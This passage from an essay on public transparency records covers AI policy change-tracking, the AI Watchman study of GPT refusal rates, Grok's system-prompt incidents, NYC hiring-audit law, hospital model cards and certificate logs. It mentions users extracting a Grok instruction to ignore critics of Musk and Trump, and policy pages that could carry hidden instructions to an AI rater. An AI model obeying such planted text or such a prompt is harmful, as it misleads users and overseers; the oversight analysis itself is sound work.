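The nine companies' 74 versions represent 65 updates, which contained about 53 edits each on average. Many of the revealing edits were small. Mistral said it used "best practices" to filter personal information out of its training data, and later changed this to "good practices". OpenAI removed the "may" from a sentence beginning "we may aggregate" in its European policy, which turned a possibility into a commitment, and later put the word back. A program finds such edits easily, but a person skimming a list of 53 could miss them.

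Companies often updated their policies when they launched products, but changes that followed action by a regulator took longer. OpenAI added explanations of its legal basis for using data a month after Italy banned ChatGPT in March 2023, and xAI added a European section nearly three months after Ireland's regulator went to court over the data used to train Grok. Tao and colleagues warn that the timing doesn't prove what caused the changes. They compared the edits only with product launches and regulatory action, so they can't tell whether complaints from readers ever changed a policy.

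### Testing the model instead of the document

A company can also change how a model behaves without changing any document. To detect this, outsiders have to give the model the same test repeatedly. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for this called AI Watchman. Every two weeks, it asks models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues, and counts how often they refuse. It always uses the pages as they stood in June 2025, so later edits to Wikipedia can't affect the results.

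The system confirmed OpenAI's announcement that GPT-5 refused less often than the older GPT-4.1, at 1.2% of pages against 3.9%. The system also found changes that OpenAI hadn't announced. Between August 18 and September 1, 2025, GPT-4.1's refusals on the topic of Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not increase. In early September, GPT-5's refusals on abortion rose from zero to 20%, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% a week later.

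The changes are smaller than these percentages suggest. The researchers kept about ten pages per topic, so the rise on Israel amounts to roughly four pages, and the rise for GPT-5 on abortion comes from two. The same model may also answer a request one day and refuse it the next, as GPT-4.1 did with 173 of the pages.

Dai and colleagues therefore ran several of the abortion tests on GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. The model explicitly refused to repeat the page "Abortion" 88 times and avoided doing so in the other 12. It refused "History of abortion" every time, and never refused an unrelated page on skilled workers. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had repeated that page in the regular tests. A single test had happened to get one of the less common answers. The model's behavior on abortion probably did change, but the reruns don't show why. The researchers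 note that Texas was passing a bill on abortion medication that week, but they call any connection speculation.

AI Watchman can also miscount refusals. It detects most of them by searching for phrases such as "I can't repeat", which the researchers collected from each model's first round of answers. If a company trains a model to decline in different words, the count falls even if the model helps no more often. Newer models increasingly give a partial or altered answer without saying so, and the main figures exclude these cases. Some of GPT-5's apparent openness may therefore come from a change in how it refuses.

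### Change logs and Grok's instructions

Companies could make much of this work unnecessary by keeping good change logs, because they know what they changed and why, while a tracker can only show that the wording is different. But companies also decide what to list and how much to explain. Anthropic's log for the Fable 5 system card, for example, left readers to work out how the safeguards had changed. A company's log is most useful when an independent archive holds the earlier copy, so readers can check whether the log is complete.

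System prompts need this kind of record more than most documents, because a company can change a model's behaviour for millions of people by editing one sentence. For example, in February 2025 users got Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to reveal an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed the line and said an employee had added it without approval. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed another unauthorised change and started publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, where anyone can see each edit.

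In early July, xAI added a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Journalists at The Verge found the edit in the public files and reported it within a couple of days. On July 8, Grok posted a series of antisemitic comments, and xAI then deleted the line. Publication had partly worked as intended, since outsiders found the change and understood what it might do, but nobody outside xAI could make the company reverse it.

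The published line may not have been the main cause. xAI later blamed an update to other code, which had been active for 16 hours. Outsiders can read a published prompt, but they can't see what else the company's software adds before the model answers. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Chan describes a possible remedy called hardware-signed attestation. The computer running the model would produce a cryptographic signature that lets outsiders check that the prompt in use matches the published one. This might slow the system down. Chan attributes the July comments to an unauthorised change and notes that the safety framework xAI published the following month described no measures to prevent such changes.

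### How much of the reading AI can do

Trackers are weakest at deciding whether a change matters, and language models look well suited to that step. A model can read 53 edits in seconds and doesn't get bored by repeated trivial ones, such as loading signs. One person can now build such a service. *Terms of Service Tracker*, by the programmer eric-mc2, describes a free website that compares old policy pages from the Wayback Machine and has Anthropic's Claude rate each change's significance.

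The description includes no figure for how often Claude is right. The closest measurement in this field is MIT's test on ten entries from the AI Incident Database, but rating how badly someone was hurt is a different task from working out what a new word in a safety framework permits.

Researchers could test the model properly at little expense by taking a few hundred real edits, having lawyers and safety specialists mark the ones that weaken a commitment, and counting the model's misses separately from its false alarms. The 3,463 edits in the privacy study would be a good start, though they are labeled by subject, not importance. For safety frameworks, misses matter more than false alarms, because someone can dismiss an unnecessary alert in a minute, but probably nobody will look again at a weakened promise that the model rates as "low".

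Companies could also word their documents to influence the model that rates the changes. eric-mc2 mentions that a policy page could contain hidden instructions to the model, but considers this unlikely. An AI company would be foolish to try it, since the archive would preserve the evidence. It could more easily test drafts on the models that outsiders use and keep the wording that gets the mildest rating. Trackers could make this harder by using several models and having a person read a random sample of the changes rated "low".

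With these precautions, AI could probably do most of the first reading, including checking each new system card for promised items. But an alert still has to reach someone who can act on it. A Cursor customer who dislikes the new privacy policy can cancel. Someone who learns that an AI company has weakened its safety framework can write to the company, a journalist or California's attorney general. Gallagher points out that if the company replies that the reader has misunderstood the wording, as OpenAI did in February, no independent body can settle the matter before the model is released.

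## Bias audits of hiring software in New York City

Job applicants in New York City can complain about hiring software to a public agency, while readers of AI safety frameworks have no equivalent body. Since July 2023, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced Local Law 144, the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. According to the blog post *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* (2026), the department received only two complaints about such software in two years. Students, civil rights researchers and state auditors have done most of the checking.

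### What employers must publish

The New York City Council passed *Local Law No. 144 of 2021* (2021) that November, and it became law without the mayor's signature. It applies to "automated employment decision tools", software that uses statistics or machine learning to assess people for a job or promotion and substantially assists or replaces human judgment. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guide to the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the duties fall on the employer or employment agency using the tool, even if a software company built it. The job must be based at an office in the city at least part of the time, or be a remote job attached to one.

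An independent auditor has to examine the tool every year and calculate how often it favours people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. Suppose a tool passes 60 of 200 male applicants (30%) and 30 of 150 female applicants (20%). The women's impact ratio is their selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate, or 0.67. US federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice disadvantages a group, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so this employer may keep using the tool as long as it publishes the result, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

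The employer must put a summary of the audit in the employment section of its website, or link to it from there. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants, rates and ratios for each group, and the number of applicants whose sex or race is unknown. The employer must also publish the date it began using the tool. The city keeps no central collection of these summaries.

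Employers must notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them, and say which qualifications or characteristics it will assess. They can do this in the job advertisement, by post or email, or through a general notice on their careers page.

Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) points out that the law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one job posting or one applicant. A single violation that lasted all year would cost at most $547,500. Applicants can't sue under this law.

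### Why applicants rarely complain

The department has relied mainly on complaints, a form of fire-alarm oversight. Its guide asks people who complain to give the name and type of the tool, details of the job, any notice they received and an explanation of the suspected violation. But applicants normally learn about the tool from the notice, so if the employer never sends or posts one, their rejection looks like any other and they have no tool to name. An employer that secretly uses unaudited software is therefore less likely to face a complaint than one that announces its software and posts a slightly defective audit.

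An applicant who finds out about the tool may still not know whether the law covers it. Under the department's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could rank the same applicants with the same software, and the law might apply to only one of them because its recruiters give the ranking more weight, which applicants have no way to see.

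Complaints could also get lost. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local government, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. The Comptroller's staff had called the city's 311 information line 12 times to complain about hiring tools, and only three of the calls went to the right place. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that an operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. Some real applicants may have given up after similar calls, so the two recorded complaints may undercount the people who tried to complain.

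### Students search 391 employers

Wright and colleagues, from Cornell University, Consumer Reports and the research institute Data & Society, studied what a determined applicant could find. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers in return for extra course credit. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking at its website and its pages on the job sites LinkedIn and Indeed. Most of the employers had hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. The students didn't apply for any jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers send only to applicants.

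After checking the students' findings and emailing the employers, the researchers had 18 audits and 13 notices. Consumer Reports reports 14 audits and 12 notices in its summary, *New Research*, because it counts only the 267 employers that had jobs open in New York City at the time. The other 124 employers account for the remaining four audits and one notice. By either count, about 5% of employers had posted an audit.

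Even the notices and audits that employers had posted were hard to find. The students often ran out of time, after clicking through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit. Some employers had put the information in a website footer, others in a drop-down menu or an FAQ. One employer posted an audit under a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law didn't cover its tool.

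### What a missing audit means

The other 95% were not necessarily breaking the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use hiring software, or may use it in a way the law doesn't cover. It may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have an audit that it has chosen to keep private or has posted where nobody will find it. Some of these explanations are innocent and others are not, but an outsider can't tell which one applies. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that the public can count only the employers who comply.

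Journalists could point to Google's promise to publish a model card when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one. If an employer publishes no bias audit, they would first have to show that Local Law 144 required one, and the evidence for that is how its recruiters use the software. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. They may well have been right, but nobody outside the companies could check. The law therefore comes close to letting employers choose whether they have any duties at all, a broader choice than California's SB 53 gives AI developers by letting them decide what to promise.

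Employers also have a reason to post only good audits. A low impact ratio could become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit, which may cost far more than the city's fines, so a cautious lawyer might advise a client to withhold a bad audit and risk the fine. In interviews for a companion study, some auditors said clients had paid for audits of tools the law covered and then declined to post them. They also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Yet in the 13 different audit reports that Wright and colleagues analysed, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. One employer had taken down an audit with low ratios before the study began and didn't reply when the researchers asked about it. It may have been hiding the result or have stopped using the tool in New York.

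*Auditing the Audits* (2025), by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, covers a larger collection and reports at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This is compatible with the earlier study, which counted individual ratios rather than audits. The reports in that study had about 30 ratios each, and if low ratios occurred at random at the rate found there, about half of all reports that size would contain at least one. Many employers evidently do post audits that include an unflattering ratio. The auditors' accounts are better evidence of selective posting than the published ratios are, because nobody knows what the unpublished audits contain.

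### Collecting audits before they disappear

Gerchick and colleagues, a team of six from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and several universities, began searching for audits as soon as enforcement started. By early November 2024 they had spent hundreds of hours finding and processing 44 reports, which contained 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

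The audits were also hard to preserve. Employers and auditors often posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results. The researchers saved permanent copies, but one report vanished before they had preserved it properly, so they had to leave it out. An automatic tracker could have saved the old versions, but only after someone had found each page. The researchers found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Employers must renew the audit every year if they keep using the tool, but those without a successor report may have stopped using it.

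The audits were also hard to compare. They were published as PDFs, slides and web pages, so the researchers had to copy some of the data by hand. In 86% of the audits, they couldn't find the date the employer began using the tool, which the law requires employers to publish. In 62%, they couldn't tell which jobs the tool was for. Auditors may pool data from several employers, and different employers sometimes published identical results, so readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. The law allows test data when there is too little real data. One auditor used a random number generator to produce the applicants' scores, which can't show anything about how the tool treats real people.

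The most serious gap concerns applicants whose race or sex is unknown. They appeared in 83% of the audits, and in several they far outnumbered everyone else. The auditor leaves them out of the ratios, but they could change the result completely. Let *s* be the number of people the tool selected from a group, *a* the number who applied, and *x* the number of applicants whose group is unknown. If all the unknown applicants belonged to this group, its true selection rate would lie between

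*s*/(*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*),

depending on how many of them the tool selected. In the earlier example, 30 of 150 women passed. With 50 more applicants of unknown sex, the women's rate could be anywhere from 15% to 40%. Compared with the men's 30%, that gives an impact ratio between 0.5 and 1.33, so the published 0.67 might hide a much worse result or no disadvantage at all. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios they could test might fall below 0.8 on this assumption. It is an extreme one, as they acknowledge. If the unknown applicants were instead divided among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, 28% might.

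### What the city missed

The department then reviewed 32 companies with published audits, drawn from the lists compiled by the Cornell and ACLU teams, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible violations, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the way employers had posted the results. Nobody had fully investigated them. Because all 32 companies had published something, neither review could have identified employers that used a tool but posted nothing.

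In this case the records reached an official body with the power to act, but its staff missed most of the possible problems. They hadn't used the department's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Six months before the Comptroller's report, the commissioner at the time told the City Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She said there had been few complaints and promised to continue an "education-first approach".

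The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. Because a missing audit reveals so little, one would expect this whether or not employers were obeying the law. The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better training, checks on whether employers renew their audits, and more use of interviews and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the violations the Comptroller had identified. Timko and Schmidt, who report this response, write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.

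The department's refusal to investigate without a complaint matters most, because applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know about. Wright and colleagues had understood the law to give the department no power to start its own investigations, but the Comptroller concluded that it does. The department said it relies on complaints because its resources are limited.

### More staff in 2026

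A lack of resources is now less of an excuse for the department. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (March 2026), he told the City Council that the department had carried out 1,230 investigations in the previous year. His budget testimony in May shows that the department was authorized to employ 561 people, the most in its history, although only 409 positions were filled. Levine cited a $38.9 million settlement with Starbucks over work schedules in March and a $1.5 million settlement with Dunkin' and Taco Bell franchisees in May, but he didn't mention Local Law 144 in either statement.

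In late August the department still stated on its page about the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, that enforcement "will begin" on July 5, 2023. It did explain there which violations people could report and link to an online complaint form.

Stricter enforcement may still be coming. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale tells its clients to expect more aggressive investigations, helped by a new research and analytics division, and advises them to list the hiring tools they use. If employers follow that advice, the law may have more effect even before the department fines anyone.

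The City Council also ordered a study of how these tools affect employees, in *Local Law No. 25 of 2026*. A bill from Council Member Julie Won, described in Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026), would create an AI oversight office inside the department to receive complaints. The office would help applicants who already suspect a tool, but not those who have never heard of it.

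Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every audit to the enforcing agency, which would publish them all in one place and keep the old versions. That would solve the search and archiving problems, but an employer that submits nothing would be as hard to judge as before. The city could also require larger employers without an audit to file a signed statement that they use no tool the law covers. Officials could then choose statements at random and ask those companies to demonstrate their hiring software, without waiting for an applicant to discover that a company uses such a tool.

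## Model cards for AI in US hospital records

Job applicants in New York struggle to find employers' bias audits, but developers of US hospital software have had to make their AI records much easier to reach. Since January 2025, doctors who receive a prediction from an AI tool in their patient-record software have been able to open a model card for that tool. In October 2026 the federal government decided to abolish the cards, partly because clinicians rarely opened them. Critics replied that the most important readers were the hospital staff who buy AI tools and check their safety.

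### A card for a sepsis alert

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, runs a certification programme for health-record software. Developers take part voluntarily, but more than 96% of hospitals use certified software, according to the law firm Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A rule on certified software therefore affects nearly every hospital in the country.

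ONC's HTI-1 rule, finalised in late 2023, required developers to show users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supplied. The left-hand column below gives some of the main attributes, drawn from HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) and Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The right-hand column describes an imaginary tool that reads a patient's temperature, pulse and blood tests and alerts staff to possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

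| Attribute | Entry for the sepsis alert |
|---|---|
| Developer and funding | The record-software company, with its own money |
| Output | A risk score from 0 to 100, with an alert above 60 |
| Intended use | Adults on general wards, to prompt a nurse to examine the patient |
| Out-of-scope use | Children and intensive-care patients |
| Training data | 400,000 stays at three city hospitals, 2016–2020 |
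| Demographic data used | Age and sex, but not race |
| Validation | One hospital that supplied no training data |
| Performance | Caught 70% of sepsis cases there; one alert in eight was correct |
| Maintenance | Yearly check of accuracy |

Developers could display this information directly, let users click through to it, or link to another page. A nurse who received a sepsis alert might therefore find the card through a link beside the score. She would learn from it to expect seven false alarms for every real case, but she would still have to examine the patient to judge whether he had sepsis.

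A committee deciding whether to buy the tool for a rural hospital could make much more use of the same card. It would see that the developer had trained the model on city patients and tested it at only one other hospital, and could insist on a trial with the rural hospital's own patients before switching on the alerts. Such caution is reasonable, given that Epic, one of the largest makers of health-record software, overhauled its popular sepsis model in 2022 after critics complained of faulty alarms.

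### Why ONC dropped the cards

In December 2025 ONC proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revising seven. The final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), or HTI-5, came out on October 26, 2026. It removes only 14 criteria and revises seven. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the public comments on the cards opposed removing them, but ONC removed them, along with developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools. Both requirements end on December 28. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports projected savings of $1.55 billion, but this figure covers all the changes, so it doesn't show what the cards cost.

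ONC, then called ASTP/ONC, gave its fullest reasons in the proposal (ASTP/ONC, 2025). Developers had told it that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the cards during care. ONC also had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed even one attribute, or that a card had led any hospital to drop a bad algorithm or test one on local data.

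When ONC introduced the cards, it estimated that they would help hospitals choose better sepsis models and save up to $3 billion over ten years. It now said it had also found no research showing that hospitals were choosing or using AI any better. But the cards had been available to hospitals for less than a year, which is very little time to replace a sepsis model, let alone measure and publish the results.

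Developers of certified software also complained that other technology companies could sell similar AI to hospitals without producing cards. ONC accepted that this difference was awkward and that it had no power to regulate everyone. It added that the requirements were holding back innovation, and that removing them would comply with a January 2025 executive order against barriers to American AI. That order told agencies to review their actions under President Biden's AI order, although ONC noted that it had proposed the cards more than six months before Biden signed his order. Because several of these reasons are unrelated to whether clinicians read the cards, the cards might well have been dropped even if clinicians had been reading them.

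### Thin evidence on who opened them

ONC cited one letter for its statement about clinicians. The EHR Association, the trade group for companies that make electronic health records, sent it in April 2025, when hospitals had been using the cards for less than four months. The association's members had to build and maintain the cards. When the final rule came out, the EHR Association (2026) said it was pleased that ONC had adopted a number of its recommendations.

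The developers are probably right that few clinicians read the cards. Nonalgorithmic, which regrets the repeal, agrees that few read them at the bedside. The claim about administrators is much weaker. Nobody had to publish figures on who opened a card, so there could be no public evidence of use even if every hospital's AI committee had read every card.

ONC could have asked for figures. Elsewhere in the same proposal, it cited developers' own counts for a feature that helps clinicians merge a patient's records from different places. Epic's customers had used it to reconcile 66 million medications, and clinicians using Oracle's software had rejected 2.69 million outside medication entries a month. ONC cited this heavy use as a reason to stop requiring the feature, since developers would presumably keep it anyway. It cited low developer interest as a reason to remove other criteria. Better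 figures about the cards might therefore not have prevented their removal, but they would have shown what hospitals stood to lose.

Such figures may now be harder to get. *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026), from an investor newsletter, reports that the final rule also narrows the yearly test results that developers must publish, mainly to those for the interfaces programs use to exchange data.

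### Readers in the purchasing office

The California Department of Justice (2026) opposed the repeal in a letter signed by Attorney General Rob Bonta. Since 2022 his office had been asking hospitals how they dealt with racial bias in the algorithms they bought. Many said they relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was fair, and hospitals generally knew little about how the models worked. Some had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether this reduced bias.

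The letter describes a case in which removing race wouldn't have helped. Hospitals and insurers across the country chose patients for extra care using an algorithm that predicted medical costs as a stand-in for medical needs. Black patients often had less access to care, so their medical costs were lower, and the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. Researchers exposed the problem in 2019 by analysing the data. A card that gave the output as "predicted cost" could have alerted a specialist on a purchasing committee to the problem, though a doctor looking at one patient's score would have had little reason to think about it.

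In The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), Michael Craige, who heads the company Precoh, argues that the cards were always meant mainly for institutions. He says procurement officers needed them to compare vendors, and compliance and quality teams needed them to audit tools already in use. ONC's own forecast supports this, because the predicted $3 billion benefit was supposed to come from hospitals choosing better models. ONC nevertheless justified the repeal largely with a report about clinicians.

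Some evidence suggests that purchasers wanted the cards. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, part of an unofficial AI governance guide for academic medical centres, requires the source attributes whenever a hospital considers a clinical AI tool. According to the appendix, the rule led several major centres to adopt the model card format in their own governance programmes. The California letter cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, in which about 90% of more than 150 responses rated AI transparency as important. The coalition, whose members include hospitals and technology companies, also introduced its own model cards in 36 health systems.

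This evidence does not show how often purchasers read the federal cards or changed a decision because of one. Survey respondents can easily say that transparency matters, whether or not they read the cards. California's inquiry began more than two years before the cards appeared, so it shows that hospitals lacked information but not whether they used it once they had it. Hospitals that had been content with a vendor's assurance may have filed the card without reading it.

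Federal law gives hospitals a reason to read model cards. They must make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability, and the cards listed the demographic data each tool used. According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC defended repealing the card requirement partly by pointing to this nondiscrimination rule, which will be harder for hospitals to follow without the cards.

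### What a count of views would miss

Even accurate view counts could mislead, because a purchasing committee needs to read a card only occasionally. Suppose a hospital has 20 predictive tools that together produce 365,000 alerts a year. If five committee members each read every card once a year and nobody else reads any, the cards get 100 views, or one for every 3,650 alerts. An official who saw only that rate could conclude that the cards were useless, although the committee had read all of them.

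To settle the dispute, ONC would need counts of card views, broken down by the reader's job and by whether the hospital was buying, reviewing or using the tool. It would also need to know about cards that vendors sent directly to purchasers, which the software wouldn't record. The most important evidence would be committee records from a sample of hospitals, showing how often a card led them to reject a tool, restrict its use or test it locally. If committees had hardly ever done so, ONC would have been right to drop the requirement, whoever the cards were meant for. But clinicians' lack of interest would hardly matter if, for example, one hospital in ten had used a card to avoid a bad sepsis model.

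The repeal shows how a record can lose its legal protection because the wrong people were expected to read it. Clinicians were the obvious audience because the cards were on their screens. The developers who paid for the cards could see that clinicians ignored them and had a strong incentive to tell ONC. If committees used the cards, they did so in private meetings that left no public trace. If the government had asked only home buyers about the toxic-emissions disclosures that Fung and colleagues studied, it might have abolished those too, even though regulators were using them.

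ONC could have dropped the requirement to show the cards to clinicians but still made developers give them to each hospital. This would have addressed the complaint about busy doctors and might have saved developers some of the cost. Craige goes further and proposes machine-readable cards with version histories that hospitals, insurers and accrediting bodies could check continuously. That seems a better use of developers' time than building another screen for nurses, and it would make changes much easier to find.

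### What hospitals can still demand

The repeal doesn't stop a hospital from asking for a card. Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification* points out that contracts and market demand may preserve features that ONC no longer certifies. Developers have already built cards for their existing tools, so a large customer could probably get them to continue. But a card for an outdated version of a model can be worse than no card. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require the 31 attributes in the purchase agreement and again with every update.

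Hospitals can't rely on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for the missing information. Craige notes that many clinical AI tools fall outside the FDA's authority, including some that hospitals build themselves. Even for devices the FDA has cleared, most public summaries lack details such as the study's size and the kinds of patients in it.

A card also can't show how a tool performs after the hospital starts using it. Nonalgorithmic recommends recording the alerts that staff override and the decisions they reverse. Its example is a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests and human reviewers raised this to 84%, reversing more than half of the cases the AI hadn't approved. The public learned this only because a campaign group sued for the records.

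Large academic centres are best placed to do all this because they have AI committees, lawyers, data specialists and business that a vendor doesn't want to lose. A small rural hospital may have none of these. ONC took that problem seriously for its privacy and security criteria. It had proposed removing all 13 but kept them after most commenters objected. Gayed explains that small and rural providers were especially worried because they have the least power to get such features written into a contract.

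The same argument applies to model cards, perhaps more strongly, because a hospital without data specialists depends more on what the developer discloses. In June, *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* (Olsen, 2026) reported that the health sector had also told the department it wanted help evaluating AI tools.

Small hospitals could still benefit from the demands of large ones. A developer that has written a card for one large customer can send it to every other customer at almost no cost, unless the contract keeps it confidential. Hospitals that buy together could insist that developers do so, and large hospitals could refuse to sign contracts that stop them from sharing cards. A rural hospital would still have to find out whether the tool works on its own patients, but would at least know where the developer had tested it.

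## Public logs of website certificates

A hospital committee needs specialist knowledge to judge a model card, but a website owner can check a certificate by asking whether they ordered it. Public logs let owners make this check for nearly every certificate that browsers accept. In 2015 Google used the logs to find an unauthorised certificate for its own domain within four days. In 2025 Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that runs some of these logs, learned from outsiders about certificates it had missed for 18 months.

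### What a certificate does

A website certificate is a signed file that ties a domain name to a cryptographic key. When a customer opens her bank's website, her browser uses the certificate to check that it has reached the bank's server, then encrypts the connection. Organisations called certificate authorities issue these files and are supposed to check first that the applicant controls the domain.

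Suppose a thief runs the Wi-Fi in a café and has tricked an authority into giving him a certificate for a bank's website. He can send customers to his own copy of the site, and their browsers will show no warning while they type in their passwords. He needs control of the traffic as well as the certificate, so a wrongly issued certificate doesn't hurt anyone by itself.

Browser and operating system makers decide which authorities to trust, and a trusted authority can generally issue a certificate for any site. Li, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *The Invisible Side of Certificate Transparency*, counted 386 top-level authorities on the lists of Microsoft, Apple and Mozilla in October 2018. A bank's website therefore depends on the competence of hundreds of authorities the bank has never dealt with. In 2011, someone hacked one such authority, the Dutch company DigiNotar, and issued hundreds of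 rogue certificates. According to *SoK* (2023), a survey of transparency logs, engineers developed Certificate Transparency to address incidents like this.

### From the authority to the alert

The system works in five steps:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a near-final version, called a precertificate, to several public logs.
2. Each log returns a signed receipt, which is a promise to add the entry within a fixed time, typically 24 hours.
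3. The authority puts the receipts into the finished certificate, which the website shows to every visitor's browser.
4. The browser checks the receipts. If they are missing or invalid, it shows a warning instead of the page.
5. Programs called monitors download the new entries, search them for particular domain names and tell the owners what they find.

The logs are append-only, so operators can add entries but can't secretly change or delete old ones. Each log regularly signs a short code calculated from all its entries. If an operator altered an old entry, the code would no longer match, and anyone who had kept an earlier code could prove the change.

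In the first four steps, nobody asks the bank whether it wanted the certificate. A thief's certificate gets the same receipts as an honest one, and browsers will accept it. Someone can detect the fraud by checking the log, but *SoK* warns that fraudulent certificates "may be logged but not spotted".

### Google finds a certificate it didn't order

In January 2015, Google's Chrome browser began requiring log receipts for Extended Validation certificates, for which the certificate authority also investigates the organisation behind the site. On September 14, Thawte, a brand of the security company Symantec, issued an Extended Validation precertificate for google.com that Google hadn't requested. Four days later, Somogyi and Eijdenberg (2015) announced in *Improved Digital Certificate Security* that Google had found it in the logs and blocked it in Chrome. Symantec said it came from an internal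 test, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Sacks Staff After Issuing Unauthorized Google Certs* reported that several employees lost their jobs.

Symantec then disclosed 23 unauthorised test certificates, covering five organisations. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google found several more using only the logs and "a few minutes of work". After a second search, Symantec announced on October 12 that it had found another 164, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered. Google responded by requiring Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 1, 2016, and to undergo an outside security audit.

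Some of the test certificates were for opera.com, which belongs to another browser maker. Opera's *Misissued certificates* says the company heard about them the following week. Opera may have been unable to find them itself, because Chrome did not yet require authorities to log ordinary certificates. Chrome extended the rule to all new certificates in April 2018, and Apple followed that October.

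Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher with much less power than Google, made the second discovery. On January 19, 2017, he posted an analysis of the logs on a public Mozilla discussion list. Symantec's *Issue T* says he had identified about 270 suspicious certificates from several authorities, including Symantec, by looking for words such as "test". The investigation that followed revealed that Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight and had known for some time about those organisations' security weaknesses.

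Google proposed severe penalties in March, as Böck (2017) reported in *Google plans to distrust all current Symantec certificates*. After a long public debate, the Chrome team and others agreed on a plan at the end of July. According to Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), this case was separate from the 2015 one but part of the same pattern of problems. Symantec decided to sell its certificate business to its competitor DigiCert.

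Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes how Chrome then withdrew trust in stages. In spring 2018 it stopped accepting certificates that Symantec had issued before June 2016, many of which outsiders had never been able to check in a log. That October it began rejecting the rest. Ayer's post took 21 months to have its full effect, partly because Google wanted to give thousands of innocent websites time to replace their certificates.

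In 2015 Google was the victim, but it also ran some of the logs and made a browser, which let it punish Symantec. Ayer had neither advantage, and neither would a small shop that found a false certificate for its own site. The browser makers still acted on Ayer's evidence because he had posted it where they already discussed which authorities to trust. They also didn't need a court's approval. The Midas Project, by comparison, took its complaints about OpenAI to an attorney general, who has announced no action on them.

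### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare runs a free service at the internet address 1.1.1.1 that turns website names into the numeric addresses computers use. Millions of devices rely on it, and some encrypt their requests and use a certificate to check that they have reached Cloudflare. Ars Technica's *The number of mis-issued 1.1.1.1 certificates grows. Here’s the latest* (2025) explained that someone with a false certificate might have been able to read those requests or send people to malicious sites.

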